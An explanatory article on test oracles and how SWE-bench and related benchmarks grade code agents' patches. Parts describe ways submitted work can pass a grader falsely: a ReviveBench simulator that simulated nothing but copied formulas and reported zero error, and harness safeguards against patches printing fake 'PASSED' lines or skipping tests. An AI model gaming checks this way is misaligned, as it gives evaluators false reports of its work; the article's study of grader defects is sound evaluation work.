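# Why repository-level software benchmarks such as SWE-bench lack input-output oracles, and how that shapes the evaluation of code agents

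## Background: issues, patches, tests and oracles

Repository-level software benchmarks measure how well AI systems can change existing software. Each task pairs a past version of a real codebase with a request, usually a bug report, and the AI system must edit the code to fulfil the request. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench. AI companies came to quote scores on it, or on a later version, when they released new models.

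A change to a large program is harder to grade than an arithmetic sum because there is no answer key. Many different edits can fix the same bug, and a good edit has to leave the whole program behaving properly, including on inputs that nobody thought to write down. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench therefore run a limited set of tests on the edited code and count the task as solved if every test passes. Most of those tests come from ordinary software development, so this section first follows one bug through that process.

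### From a bug report to a merged fix

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository. GitHub, the website that hosts the projects in SWE-bench, likens a repository to a project's folder: it holds all the files, along with the revision history of each. Suppose that a small repository of tools for handling time contains the following Python function (the example is invented), which turns a text such as "1h30m" into a number of minutes:

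```
def parse_duration(text):
    hours, minutes = text.rstrip("m").split("h")
    return int(hours) * 60 + int(minutes)
```

The function strips the final "m", splits the text at the "h" and requires a number on each side. A user who calls it on "45m" gets an error because the text has no "h". The user opens an issue, a public post attached to the repository in which anyone can report a problem or suggest an improvement. It reads: "parse_duration crashes if the hours or the minutes are missing. For example, parse_duration("45m") should return 45."

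A developer on the project edits the function in a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the edits into the main version. Colleagues comment line by line and ask for changes, and automated checks run in the meantime. In the sequence that GitHub's *About pull requests* lays out, the merge comes last, after the reviews and the required checks. The edits themselves make up a patch. In the usual notation a minus sign marks each line that the patch removes and a plus sign each line that it adds:

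```
 def parse_duration(text):
-    hours, minutes = text.rstrip("m").split("h")
+    hours, minutes = 0, 0
+    if "h" in text:
+        hours, text = text.split("h")
+    if text:
+        minutes = text.rstrip("m")
     return int(hours) * 60 + int(minutes)
```

The new version starts both numbers at zero and fills in whichever of them the text supplies.

The pull request also adds a unit test, `assert parse_duration("45m") == 45`. A unit test is a few lines of code that run one part of the program on a chosen input and check the result. An `assert` line raises an error if the condition after it is false. The project already had one test for this function, `assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 90`. The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, while the older test passes on both. Programmers rerun old tests after every change to catch regressions, which are things that used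 to work and no longer do. A test used this way is called a regression test.

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from merged pull requests like this one. They call the developers' merged fix the gold patch. The test for "45m" is a fail-to-pass test because it fails before the gold patch is applied and passes afterward. The test for "1h30m" is a pass-to-pass test because it passes both before and after.

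### Code agents

A code agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. The SWE-bench website describes a very simple one, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The model writes a command, for instance to search the files for a function's name. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. The loop ends when the model submits its work or runs out of turns. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) sets the limit at 50 turns.

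The first systems that Jimenez and colleagues tried on SWE-bench had no such loop. A keyword search picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its patch in a single attempt from those files and the issue. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By July 2025 the SWE-bench team was reporting 65% for mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of Python, though on a subset of tasks that people had screened for faults.

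If the duration bug were a task, an agent would receive the issue text and the repository as it stood just before the fix. It could run the function, reproduce the crash, try edits and write its own tests. It would not see the pull request, the gold patch or the new test for "45m", so that test is called a hidden test. Afterwards, the harness (the software that sets up the codebase and records the result) applies the agent's patch to a clean copy and runs both tests. If both pass, the task counts as resolved.

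### Test oracles and their two errors

In the line `assert parse_duration("45m") == 45`, the left side is code to run, and the right side is the expected result, which somebody had to know. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on a given input is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour.

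The most convenient kind of oracle is an input-output oracle, which gives the correct output for any valid input. A tester who has one can check a program by running it and comparing its output with the oracle's. Testers seldom do, so they work with partial oracles, which settle only some cases. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* credits the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker with making this point in 1980 and illustrates it with a multiplication. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but anybody can tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

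The two tests of `parse_duration` are also a partial oracle, because they check only "1h30m" and "45m". An agent could write a patch that handles any text with one part, such as "45m", by dropping the last letter and returning the number. Then "45m" gives 45 and "1h30m" still gives 90, so both tests pass. But "2h" gives 2 instead of 120, even though the user had complained about durations without minutes as well as durations without hours. Passing this patch is a false acceptance, which means that the grader accepts a patch that does not do what the issue asked.

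Graders can also reject a correct solution, which is called a false rejection. Suppose that during review a colleague had asked for a clearer error message for invalid input such as "soon", and the developer had added the message and a test that checks its exact wording. An agent working from the issue alone could handle every duration properly and still fail, because the issue doesn't give that wording.

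| | The patch passes all the tests | The patch fails at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| **It does what the issue asked** | Correct acceptance: the developers' own fix | False rejection: every duration works, but the error message has other wording |
| **It does not do what the issue asked** | False acceptance: "45m" gives 45, but "2h" gives 2 | Correct rejection: "45m" still causes an error |

A benchmark score counts the patches in the left-hand column, but someone who wants to know how good an agent is at fixing software needs the count in the top row. The two counts can match by chance if false acceptances are as common as false rejections.

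Kaner calls an oracle's two possible errors the miss, in which it accepts unacceptable behaviour, and the false alarm, in which it rejects acceptable behaviour. In one of Kaner's examples of a miss, a program correctly adds 2 and 2 but takes ten hours, and a test that checks only the answer passes it. Barr and colleagues express the same distinction in logic. Let *G*(*a*) mean that a behaviour *a* is acceptable, and *D*(*a*) that the oracle accepts it. The oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), which rules out misses, and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), which rules out false alarms. An oracle that is both would agree with *G* on every behaviour it judges. Barr and colleagues treat *G* as a purely conceptual standard that nobody can know in full except in trivial cases.

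The patches in the left-hand column are all plausible. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch plausible if it gives correct outputs on every input in the test suite. They studied an older generation of automatic repair programs, which produced many candidate patches and kept those that passed the tests.

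A correct patch must be more than plausible, but researchers define correctness differently. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on automated patch assessment, calls a plausible patch correct only if it behaves the same as the developer's intended fix. It calls any other plausible patch overfitting, meaning that the patch fits the tests but not their purpose. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, instead judge correctness against the requirement. The patched program must behave as intended across its whole range of use, but it may differ from the developers' own version.

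The choice matters even for a function of a few lines. The old `parse_duration` raised an error on empty text, and the merged fix returns 0. A patch that keeps the error differs from the developers' code, but the user never mentioned empty text, and many programmers would prefer the error. For a benchmark that gives the agent only the issue, the requirement looks like the fairer standard, and the table follows it. The definition in *ComPass* also excludes false rejection, because a patch that fails a test is not plausible and so cannot be correct, even if it solves the user's problem.

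### Function-level and repository-level benchmarks

Before SWE-bench, most coding benchmarks had models write one function at a time. The standard example is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). One problem gives the model the function name `incr_list`, its argument type (a list), a one-line description ("Return list with elements incremented by 1") and two examples, the first showing that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the body of the function, and the benchmark runs an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem to check it.

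Before researchers began running tests on generated code, they mostly graded it by how closely its text matched a reference solution. They often used BLEU, a score for overlapping wording that came from machine translation. Chen and colleagues objected that a vast number of differently written programs behave identically. They also found that incorrect programs often got higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

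An average of 7.7 tests does not cover every possible list either, so HumanEval can also pass a wrong program. But its tests are easy to extend, because the request is close to complete, the function is self-contained, and each problem comes with a reference solution that computes the right output for any valid input. Anyone who distrusts the tests can generate a thousand more lists and compare the program's outputs with the reference solution's. So in practice, a problem like `incr_list` has an input-output oracle, even though the published tests check only a few inputs. Much the same is true of two other collections that Deng and colleagues group with HumanEval: MBPP, with about 1,000 beginners' problems in Python, and APPS, with 10,000 problems, many of which call for a short program that reads some input and prints an answer.

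The average SWE-bench issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, excluding tests. The gold patch changes an average of 32.8 lines across 1.7 files and three functions. The model is not told which files to change or what to name any new functions. Jimenez and colleagues consider this freedom one of the benchmark's strengths, since a model can find a solution that the developers did not think of. It also means that a grader has to evaluate programs whose structure was not specified in advance.

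Some issues come close to a function-level problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in which a user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test runs `kernS` on that text and checks that it returns the matching expression. But the issue implies the correct output for only that input. Many issues give no correct output at all, and a request for a new feature may not even specify the inputs.

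### The SWE-bench family, 2023 to 2026

Several benchmarks carry the SWE-bench name, but not all of them come from the original team. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, produced SWE-bench Pro independently.

- 2023: Jimenez and colleagues release SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.
- August 2024: OpenAI and the original team release SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of those tasks that software developers had checked by hand.
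- October 2024: the SWE-bench team adds SWE-bench Multimodal, in which the issues include images.
- September 2025: Deng and colleagues at Scale AI release SWE-bench Pro, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories in several programming languages. They publish 731 of the tasks and keep the rest private.
- February 2026: in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announces that it has stopped reporting scores on Verified, and recommends Pro in its place.
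- July 2026: OpenAI withdraws that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8. OpenAI names no successor this time, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* points out, and calls on others in the field to build new benchmarks.

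## Why a change to a repository has no complete input-output oracle

Software testers studied this problem long before there were code agents. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker's paper "On Testing Non-testable Programs" discussed programs that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, engineers use a program to calculate the stresses in a new bridge because they don't already know them.

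In a repository task, a developer can usually say what the program should do with a particular input. But an input-output oracle has to cover every valid input. It needs a defined domain (the inputs that count as valid), an output that a tester can observe, and a rule that gives the right output for each input. A self-contained function can have all three, though even then someone has to do much of the work by hand.

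### Completing the oracle for a single function

Liu, Xia and colleagues did that work for HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), using a tool called EvalPlus. For each of the 164 problems, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and asked it for about 30 demanding inputs. EvalPlus then made small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. It ran the evaluated model's program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared the results, a method called differential testing. By their count, the average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

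One program they caught was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that does not keep order. HumanEval's tests happened to use lists whose sorted order survived the conversion. A new test with [6, 8, 1] as both lists exposed the mistake.

The reference solution may return anything on an input it was never meant to handle, so a program that disagrees with it on such an input isn't necessarily wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote conditions by hand for 83 of the problems, such as `assert n > 0`, and discarded any input that violated them.

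Rewriting every HumanEval reference solution and comparing the new versions with the old also revealed defects in 18 of the originals. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of HumanEval's tests had revealed this. Repairing reference solutions this way is feasible when a problem fits in a few lines and one person can rewrite the whole solution.

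### One issue, two functions

An issue in a large codebase provides much less to check a solution against. The task django-11276, from SWE-bench Verified, concerns `escape()`, a function in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The function replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes, so that browsers display them as ordinary text. Dufresne, in *Use Python stdlib html.escape() to in django.utils.html.escape()*, proposed replacing its contents with a call to a function that comes with Python. Django's version duplicated that function and was slower, at 4.03 microseconds per call against 2.45. Their outputs differ only for the apostrophe, which Django turned into `&#39;` and Python turns into `&#x27;`. Browsers display both as an apostrophe.

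A second Django function, `urlize()`, finds web addresses in a text and makes them clickable. The text may already have gone through `escape()`, so `urlize()` has to turn the codes back into characters before it builds the link. It used its own short list of codes, which contained `&#39;` but not `&#x27;`. Dufresne (2019), in *File unescape.patch of Package python-Django.18994*, therefore changed both functions. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch from an agent called Trae that changed only `escape()`.

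The following table shows what happens to an invented address, `http://example.com/joe's`, when it passes through both functions. A browser sends the server only the part of a web address before the `#`.

| | Before the change | Only `escape()` changed | Both functions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End of the address after `escape()`** | `/joe&#39;s` | `/joe&#x27;s` | `/joe&#x27;s` |
| **What `urlize()` turns it back into** | `/joe's` | `/joe&#x27;s` | `/joe's` |
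| **Page that the browser requests** | `/joe's` | `/joe&` | `/joe's` |

Trae's patch breaks links that used to work, but it passes all the developers' tests. Li and colleagues explain that no test exercises the path from one function to the other. Their explanation is slightly simplified, because the merged fix did update three expected results in the tests of `urlize()`. In all three, however, the apostrophe is outside any web address, so the list of codes inside `urlize()` doesn't affect the result.

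### Where the domain, the output and the rule go missing

Dufresne's issue never mentions `urlize()`, and nobody reading it could list the inputs on which a solution has to work. They include any escaped text that reaches a function that depends on the old code, and websites built with Django may contain such functions too. A program's surroundings can also affect whether a solution works. Barr and colleagues treat anything that can change a program's behaviour as part of the stimulus, including its configuration, the platform and the contents of a database. In django-11239, the fix has to pass on several security settings for a database connection, but the developers' test checks only one of them. In django-10973, the test always starts with no database password in the environment, so it passed a deliberately faulty version, built by Li and colleagues, that fails when a password is already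 there.

The output is just as hard to define, because someone has to decide which differences matter. Shortly after Dufresne's fix was merged, the Django contributor Claude Paroz complained that the project's tool for comparing web pages treated `&#39;` and `&#x27;` as different. The project then changed the tool to treat them as equal. That is right for a browser, but a program that searches the raw text for `&#39;` will not find `&#x27;`. In django-9296, the type of the output also matters, since a loop over a paginator should produce page objects, which other code relies on. The test converts the result to a list and checks only the contents, so three faulty versions that return raw data pass.

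Some of what Dufresne asked for does not affect the text that `escape()` returns. A programmer could keep Django's slow duplicate and change only its code for the apostrophe. `escape()` would then return exactly the text that the tests require, but the duplication and slowness that prompted the issue would remain.

That leaves the rule. Programmers who modify a program usually have one good source of right answers, which is the program as it was before. Regression testing relies on it. But people open issues because they want the program to behave differently somewhere, and there the old version gives the wrong answer. Barr and colleagues have a formula for an oracle after a change in requirements. In slightly adapted notation, where *D*(*a*) again means that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, it reads:

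```
D_new(a) = D_change(a)   if the request changes the verdict on a
D_new(a) = D_old(a)      otherwise
```

Fail-to-pass tests sample the behaviours covered by the first line of the formula, and pass-to-pass tests sample those covered by the second. To apply the formula to every behaviour, a grader would have to know which line covers each one, and an issue seldom specifies this. In django-11276, text with an apostrophe should now be output differently, while links should still lead where they did before. A grader that compared the output of the old and new versions of Django character by character would flag every page with an escaped apostrophe. The pages with broken links would be among them, but a person would have to know what to look for to find them.

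### The gold patch as a reference solution

The developers' fix, called the gold patch, produces the only available version of the program that is supposed to have the new behaviour. A benchmark could therefore use the gold patch as EvalPlus uses a reference solution. It would generate new inputs, run the developers' version and the agent's version on them, and fail the agent if the outputs differ.

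Comparing outputs with a reference solution on random inputs would work for half of django-11276. The issue names Python's `html.escape()` as the reference, so a grader could compare Django's `escape()` with it on a million random strings. A patch that calls Python's function but leaves `urlize()` unchanged would match on every string. The grader would catch the omission only if someone thought to test `urlize()` too.

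PROBE, a system by Li and colleagues, finds such places by making small harmful edits to the code around the gold patch and rerunning the developers' tests. If a damaged version still passes, those tests don't check the behaviour that the edit changed. A language model then writes a test that the gold patch passes and the damaged version fails. For django-11276, PROBE damaged the new code in `urlize()`. Trae's patch fails the resulting test, which checks the finished link. But PROBE only edits functions that the developers changed, so it would miss a third function that they had overlooked.

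Testing more inputs also cannot prove that two programs always agree. Barr and colleagues point out that program equivalence is undecidable, so no procedure can settle the question for every pair of programs. EvalPlus has the same limitation, but a function like `incr_list` has so few ways to go wrong that a solution that passes on 1,000 varied lists is almost certainly correct. A web framework has too many possible states to sample as thoroughly.

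A more serious objection to using the gold patch is that it does things nobody asked for. For example, the merged fix to `parse_duration` returns 0 for empty text, so differential testing would fail a patch that keeps the old error. With HumanEval, a condition on the inputs could exclude empty text from the domain, but here somebody would first have to make a product decision about whether empty text belongs in the domain.

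Wu and colleagues therefore treat a difference from the developers' version as something to inspect further. They consider the evidence strongest when the input is clearly valid and the expected behaviour follows from the requirement. They cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developers' patches in their code and some changed different places altogether. Different code may behave identically, so this count doesn't show how often correct patches differ in behaviour.

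To reduce overly specific tests, PROBE rewrites the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, and discards any new test that fails on the rewritten code. This step and a check by a language model together removed 23% of the candidate tests. Renaming variables can expose tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that depend on incidental behaviour, such as `parse_duration("")` returning 0, because the renamed code behaves the same way. PROBE relies on the language model's judgement to catch those. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may reject valid alternatives, though they found only one doubtful case among the 66 rejections they inspected by hand.

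### "But the tests are input-output checks"

A fair objection is that SWE-bench does compare outputs with known correct answers. For example, Django's test of `escape()` is a table of inputs and expected outputs. A copy of the test file in Debian's source archive lists five special characters, each with its expected code, and four patterns of surrounding text to place them in.

That is an input-output oracle for 20 strings, and quite a good one, because `escape()` treats each character separately, so a version that handles these strings correctly will probably handle others. But the table has no entry for a link with an apostrophe in it, and a thousand more rows for `escape()` would not have supplied one. Developers also write few checks. In 211 tasks for which PROBE produced additional tests, the developers' tests contained an average of 2.31 assertions, though these tasks are not typical,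 since PROBE selected them for their gaps.

The expected outputs in the table also come from one particular implementation. Suppose a programmer had called Python's function and then converted `&#x27;` back to `&#39;` so that the raw text of existing websites stayed the same. Browsers would display the same pages, and the duplicate code would be gone, but the patch would fail the tests. That failure is defensible because Dufresne had announced the switch to `&#x27;` in the issue, but other hidden tests check details that an agent cannot know.

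The developers' tests define correct behavior for a handful of inputs. Judging the code on any other input requires another way to decide what is correct.

### What testers use instead

The survey that Barr and colleagues published in 2015 sorts the available sources into four kinds. Each could check something in django-11276.

| Kind of oracle | Where the verdict comes from | What it could check in django-11276 |
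|---|---|---|
| **Specified** | A formal specification, or conditions written into the code | The output of `escape()` never contains a bare `<` or quotation mark |
| **Derived** | Other versions of the program, its documentation, or relations between its outputs | Text without apostrophes comes out as before; links still lead to the address in the text |
| **Implicit** | Faults that are faults in almost any program | No page crashes |
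| **Human** | A person's judgement | Other functions that read escaped text also need to change |

Of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concern specified oracles, more than any other kind. Few repositories could use them, because formal specifications are rare and quickly go out of date. Conditions in the code are easier to obtain, but they usually check only part of the correct behavior. The condition in the table would catch a security hole, but it would accept either code for the apostrophe.

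Derived oracles suit repositories better because a repository always has an earlier version to compare with. Another option is what Weyuker and Davis called a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to do the same job. If the two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong. Benchmark designers could compare patches from several agents and accept the majority result, but most of the agents might overlook `urlize()`.

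Testers can also check a program against itself. In an example from the survey, a tester can check a program that computes powers of *e* without knowing the value of *e* to the power 0.3, because the results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. Testers call this a metamorphic relation. Similarly, if a text contains an address, escaping the text and then making the address clickable should give a link to that same address. Testing this relation with random addresses containing apostrophes would have exposed the bug in Trae's patch, and the tester would not have had to write out any correct pages. The hard part is finding the relation. Barr and colleagues call the automatic discovery of such relations the biggest challenge in this kind of testing.

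Implicit oracles need no knowledge of what a program is for, so they are easy to apply to any repository. They would detect the original crash on `parse_duration("45m")` but not that a bad patch returns 2 for "2h". They could also raise a false alarm over "soon", where an error is the correct response.

Human judgement can cover all of this, but it takes effort. Much of the research on it tries to reduce the number of cases a person has to look at or to make each case easier to understand. In django-11276, a person caught the problem with links. The issue's title mentions only `escape()`, but the title of the merged fix mentions both functions, so somebody had noticed the connection before the fix was merged.

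### Tasks with a nearly complete oracle

A large program can have a very good oracle if its original still runs somewhere. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReviveBench, a benchmark in which some tasks require agents to restore scientific software that no longer works on current systems. One task is to get PyMOL 2.3, a program for viewing molecules, running under a much newer version of Python. The grader compares the restored program's atom counts and distances with results from PyMOL's original environment. Another task is to rebuild QuPath, a program that analyses microscope images. A successful version found 3,842 cells on a test slide, matching the official release.

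Here the old program supplies everything that an issue leaves out. The valid inputs are the ones it accepts, and the right output is whatever it produces, even if that is a mistake. If the grader's examples seem too few, someone can create more by running the original program on new inputs. The same team used this approach to test a set of agent-built tools for industrial controllers. They generated 300 random control programs and compared each run with a reference interpreter's run of the same program, and 298 matched.

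A formal specification can allow an even stronger check. Another ReviveBench task asks for a logic synthesizer, a program that turns the description of a digital circuit into a network of simple logic gates. The grader connects the description and the network to the same inputs, then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for any input on which their outputs differ. If a circuit has no memory and the solver proves that no such input exists, the two agree on every possible input, so the check is a complete input-output oracle for that circuit. But the agent has to write a synthesizer that handles any circuit a user might give it, and the proofs cover only the circuits that the grader tries.

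ReviveBench was not easy to grade, even though the team behind it knew the right answers. While building and checking it, the team found 28 defects in the grading programs. Of these, 24 made the programs reject correct work, and two made them accept incorrect work. The team had at first blamed the AI model for all but one of the 28.

One false acceptance involved a task to write a fluid-flow simulator. The specification included formulas for the correct result in certain cases, and the grader also checked an error measure that the submitted program calculated itself. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass by copying the formulas and reporting an error of zero. The team's remedy for this kind of defect is to have the grader calculate such measures itself from the files the agent submits.

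## How SWE-bench builds a grader from a merged pull request

SWE-bench needed no new tests because the developers' pull requests already contained tests, whereas ReviveBench had to write its own graders.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects among the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023. They chose popular projects because these tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors. A script kept a pull request only if the developers had merged it, its text or commit messages linked it to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and it edited a file with a word like "test" in its path. That left 11,407 candidates.

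The script then put each candidate's edits to files with a testing word in the path into the test patch, and all other edits into the gold patch. The agent's instructions come from the title and text of the issue. Early comments on a pull request sometimes suggest a fix, and the researchers saved these as optional hints but left them out of their experiments.

Old code is hard to run because each version of a project depends on particular versions of Python and of other packages. The researchers set up an environment by hand for every release of every project. A single environment per project did not suit the older releases, and one per task would have taken too much work. In that environment, a program put each candidate through these steps:

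1. Restore the code as it stood just before the pull request, and install it.
2. Apply the test patch.
3. Run the test files that the test patch edits, and save the log.
4. Apply the gold patch.
5. Run the same files again, and save a second log.

Comparing the two logs gives the task's lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The grader ignores any test that fails in the second log. Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test, since otherwise an agent could succeed by changing nothing.

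SWE-bench also excludes candidates whose first log contains an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`. Python raises these errors when code refers to something that doesn't exist, so the tests probably call a function or class that the pull request introduced. An agent that built the same feature under another name would fail those tests.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
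| Collected from 12 projects | 93,139 | 100% |
| Merged, linked to an issue and with edits to a test file | 11,407 | 12.2% |
| Runs without errors and has a fail-to-pass test | 2,294 | 2.5% |

Problems applying the patches, installing the code or running the tests generally removed half of the candidates, and the checks on the logs accounted for most of the other losses. The losses varied widely between projects. Django supplies 850 of the final tasks, or 37%, while Flask, a smaller tool for building websites, supplies 11. A SWE-bench score therefore depends heavily on how well an agent handles Django.

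*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a similar process on a much larger scale. It starts with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories and ends with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, or about one task per 920 pull requests. Many pull requests are excluded because they contain no tests. Also requiring a linked issue shrinks the pool nearly tenfold. Installation is a bottleneck here too. Even when an AI agent does the setup, only around 20% of repositories work after one attempt.

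### The verdict

To grade an agent, the harness repeats the procedure with the agent's patch in place of the gold patch. If the patch doesn't fit the code, the harness tries to repair its formatting, for example by recalculating line numbers. A patch that still doesn't fit scores zero. Otherwise the harness runs the tests and applies this rule:

```
F = the task's fail-to-pass tests
P = the task's pass-to-pass tests

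resolved = 1   if every test in F and every test in P passes
resolved = 0   otherwise

score = number of tasks resolved / number of tasks
```

In the original version, a test missing from the log counts as a failure. There is no partial credit. The median task has one fail-to-pass test, which checks the requested change, and 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check that nothing else broke.

The pass-to-pass tests catch a good number of patches that pass the fail-to-pass tests. In one experiment, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the developers had edited, and 1,078 of its patches could be applied to the code. Of these, 136 passed all their fail-to-pass tests, but 26 of those failed at least one pass-to-pass test and so did not count as resolved.

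### One task from issue to verdict

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. One of its functions reads tables in a text format called QDP, in which a command such as `READ SERR 1 2` marks the columns that have error values. In the issue behind the task astropy-14365, a user reported that the function crashed if the command was lowercase, although the QDP program accepts either case. The user included a short example file that began with `read serr 1 2` and should have loaded as a table.

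The function identifies each line of a file with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of texts. The developers made the whole pattern ignore case. They also made the function treat `no` like `NO`, the mark for a missing value, although this isn't in the issue.

Their pull request changed the test file `test_qdp.py`. One test in that file, `test_roundtrip[True]`, fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch. Another eight pass with or without the patch. One of these, `test_roundtrip[False]`, is the same test with a different setting, which presumably controls whether the test's data are in lower case.

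Claude 2 found the part of the pattern that matches commands and changed `READ [TS]ERR` to `read [ts]err`. The function then recognised lower-case commands but no longer recognised upper-case ones.

| | Old code | Claude 2's patch | Gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **`read serr 1 2`** | Not recognised | Recognised | Recognised |
| **`READ SERR 1 2`** | Recognised | Not recognised | Recognised |
| **The fail-to-pass test** | Fails | Fails | Passes |
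| **The eight pass-to-pass tests** | All pass | Some fail | All pass |
| **Verdict** | Not resolved | Not resolved | Resolved |

The user's example file should load with Claude 2's patch. The fail-to-pass test still fails, probably because Claude 2 left `NO` in upper case. But the patch also breaks every QDP file with upper-case commands, which the pass-to-pass tests detect, so it should fail even without the fail-to-pass test.

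### Which tests run

The harness ran only `test_qdp.py` from Astropy's test suite. It runs every test in the test files that the pull request edited, including old tests unrelated to the issue, and no others. If a patch to the QDP reader broke another part of Astropy, these nine tests would probably not reveal it.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark that covers seven other programming languages, uses the full test suite to select its tasks. It runs the suite on the original code, then with the new tests added, then with both the new tests and the developers' fix. If a test passes in the second run and fails in the third, the benchmark discards the pull request because the fix may have broken something. SWE-bench would keep such a pull request and ignore the test. A full suite can detect more damage, but it takes longer, and each additional test could fail for unrelated reasons.

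### Reading the log

The testing tool prints its results as text, and a program called a parser extracts the name and result of each test. Each project has its own parser, averaging 23 lines of code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these parsers misread many logs.

In the task django-13710, for instance, the log gives a test's name on one line, then a description and the result on the next. The parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. This does no harm if the parser does the same when it grades an agent. But if two tests have the same description, one result can overwrite the other. And if the parser misses a test in the gold patch's log, that test is left off the list of required tests, so an agent can break it without penalty.

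Yu and colleagues wrote a better parser and used it to correct the lists of required tests for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection meant for cheaper runs, and 271 of the 500 in Verified. When they regraded the agents' patches, 64 that had passed on Lite failed, as did 79 on Verified. These numbers come from the parser corrections alone and exclude the effect of extra tests the team wrote.

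The patches came from 44 agents on Lite and 45 on Verified, so the average agent lost fewer than two tasks, or about half a percentage point on Lite and a third of a point on Verified. These losses are small, but the top two agents on Verified were only 0.8 points apart. The team started from patches that had passed, so the counts exclude any good patches the old parser had failed.

A patch can also affect the log on purpose or by accident. SWE-bench's *Harness API*, which documents the current grading code, includes several safeguards against this:

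- A patch might print its own "PASSED" lines. The harness therefore also checks the exit status, a number that the testing tool returns when it finishes and that is normally zero if nothing went wrong. If the status is not zero but the log shows no failures, the patch fails.
- A patch might cause the testing tool to skip the fail-to-pass tests. The harness now counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure. Otherwise the test would be on neither the list of successes nor the list of failures, and the harness treats two empty lists as a perfect result.
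- For six JavaScript projects, the harness counts a test as passed unless the log shows that it failed. If the browser needed for the tests never started, every test would pass, so the harness looks for evidence that the suite ran.

Skipped pass-to-pass tests, on the other hand, now count as passed, so in this respect the rule is more lenient than in 2023.

### Environment faults and flaky tests

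A good patch can also fail because of the computer it runs on. The original harness used conda, a tool that installs packages in separate environments, and different users got different results for the same patch. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) announced a switch to Docker, which packages a program together with the system files and libraries it needs. With Docker, the gold patch consistently passed its own tests in 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks.

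*SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built from the same tasks, had more trouble and excluded 311 tasks because the gold patch caused errors or did not pass reliably. Some SymPy tests timed out, and a setup fault blocked tests in Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. In Django, web requests sometimes returned a server error even though nobody had changed the relevant code. Programmers call a test flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code.

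The gap between five unreliable tasks and 311 suggests that reliability depends heavily on the setup. Docker hasn't removed the problem everywhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, uses only the 484 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it could validate on its machines.

Because every test must pass, even rare faults add up. If each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the patch, a perfect patch with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests would fail about 5% of the time.

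Flaky tests can also corrupt a task while researchers are building it. If a flaky test happens to fail before the gold patch and pass afterward, the program records it as a fail-to-pass test even if it has nothing to do with the issue. An agent that does nothing could then get credit whenever the test passes. Running the test several times on the unfixed code would expose this mistake, but repeating it only with the gold patch applied would not if the test usually passes.

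### How people screened SWE-bench Verified

A reliable harness doesn't help if the tests require something the agent can't know. In the task scikit-learn-14520, a user points out that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores an option called `copy`, and asks why. The hidden test requires a warning with particular wording that the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible for an agent to solve.

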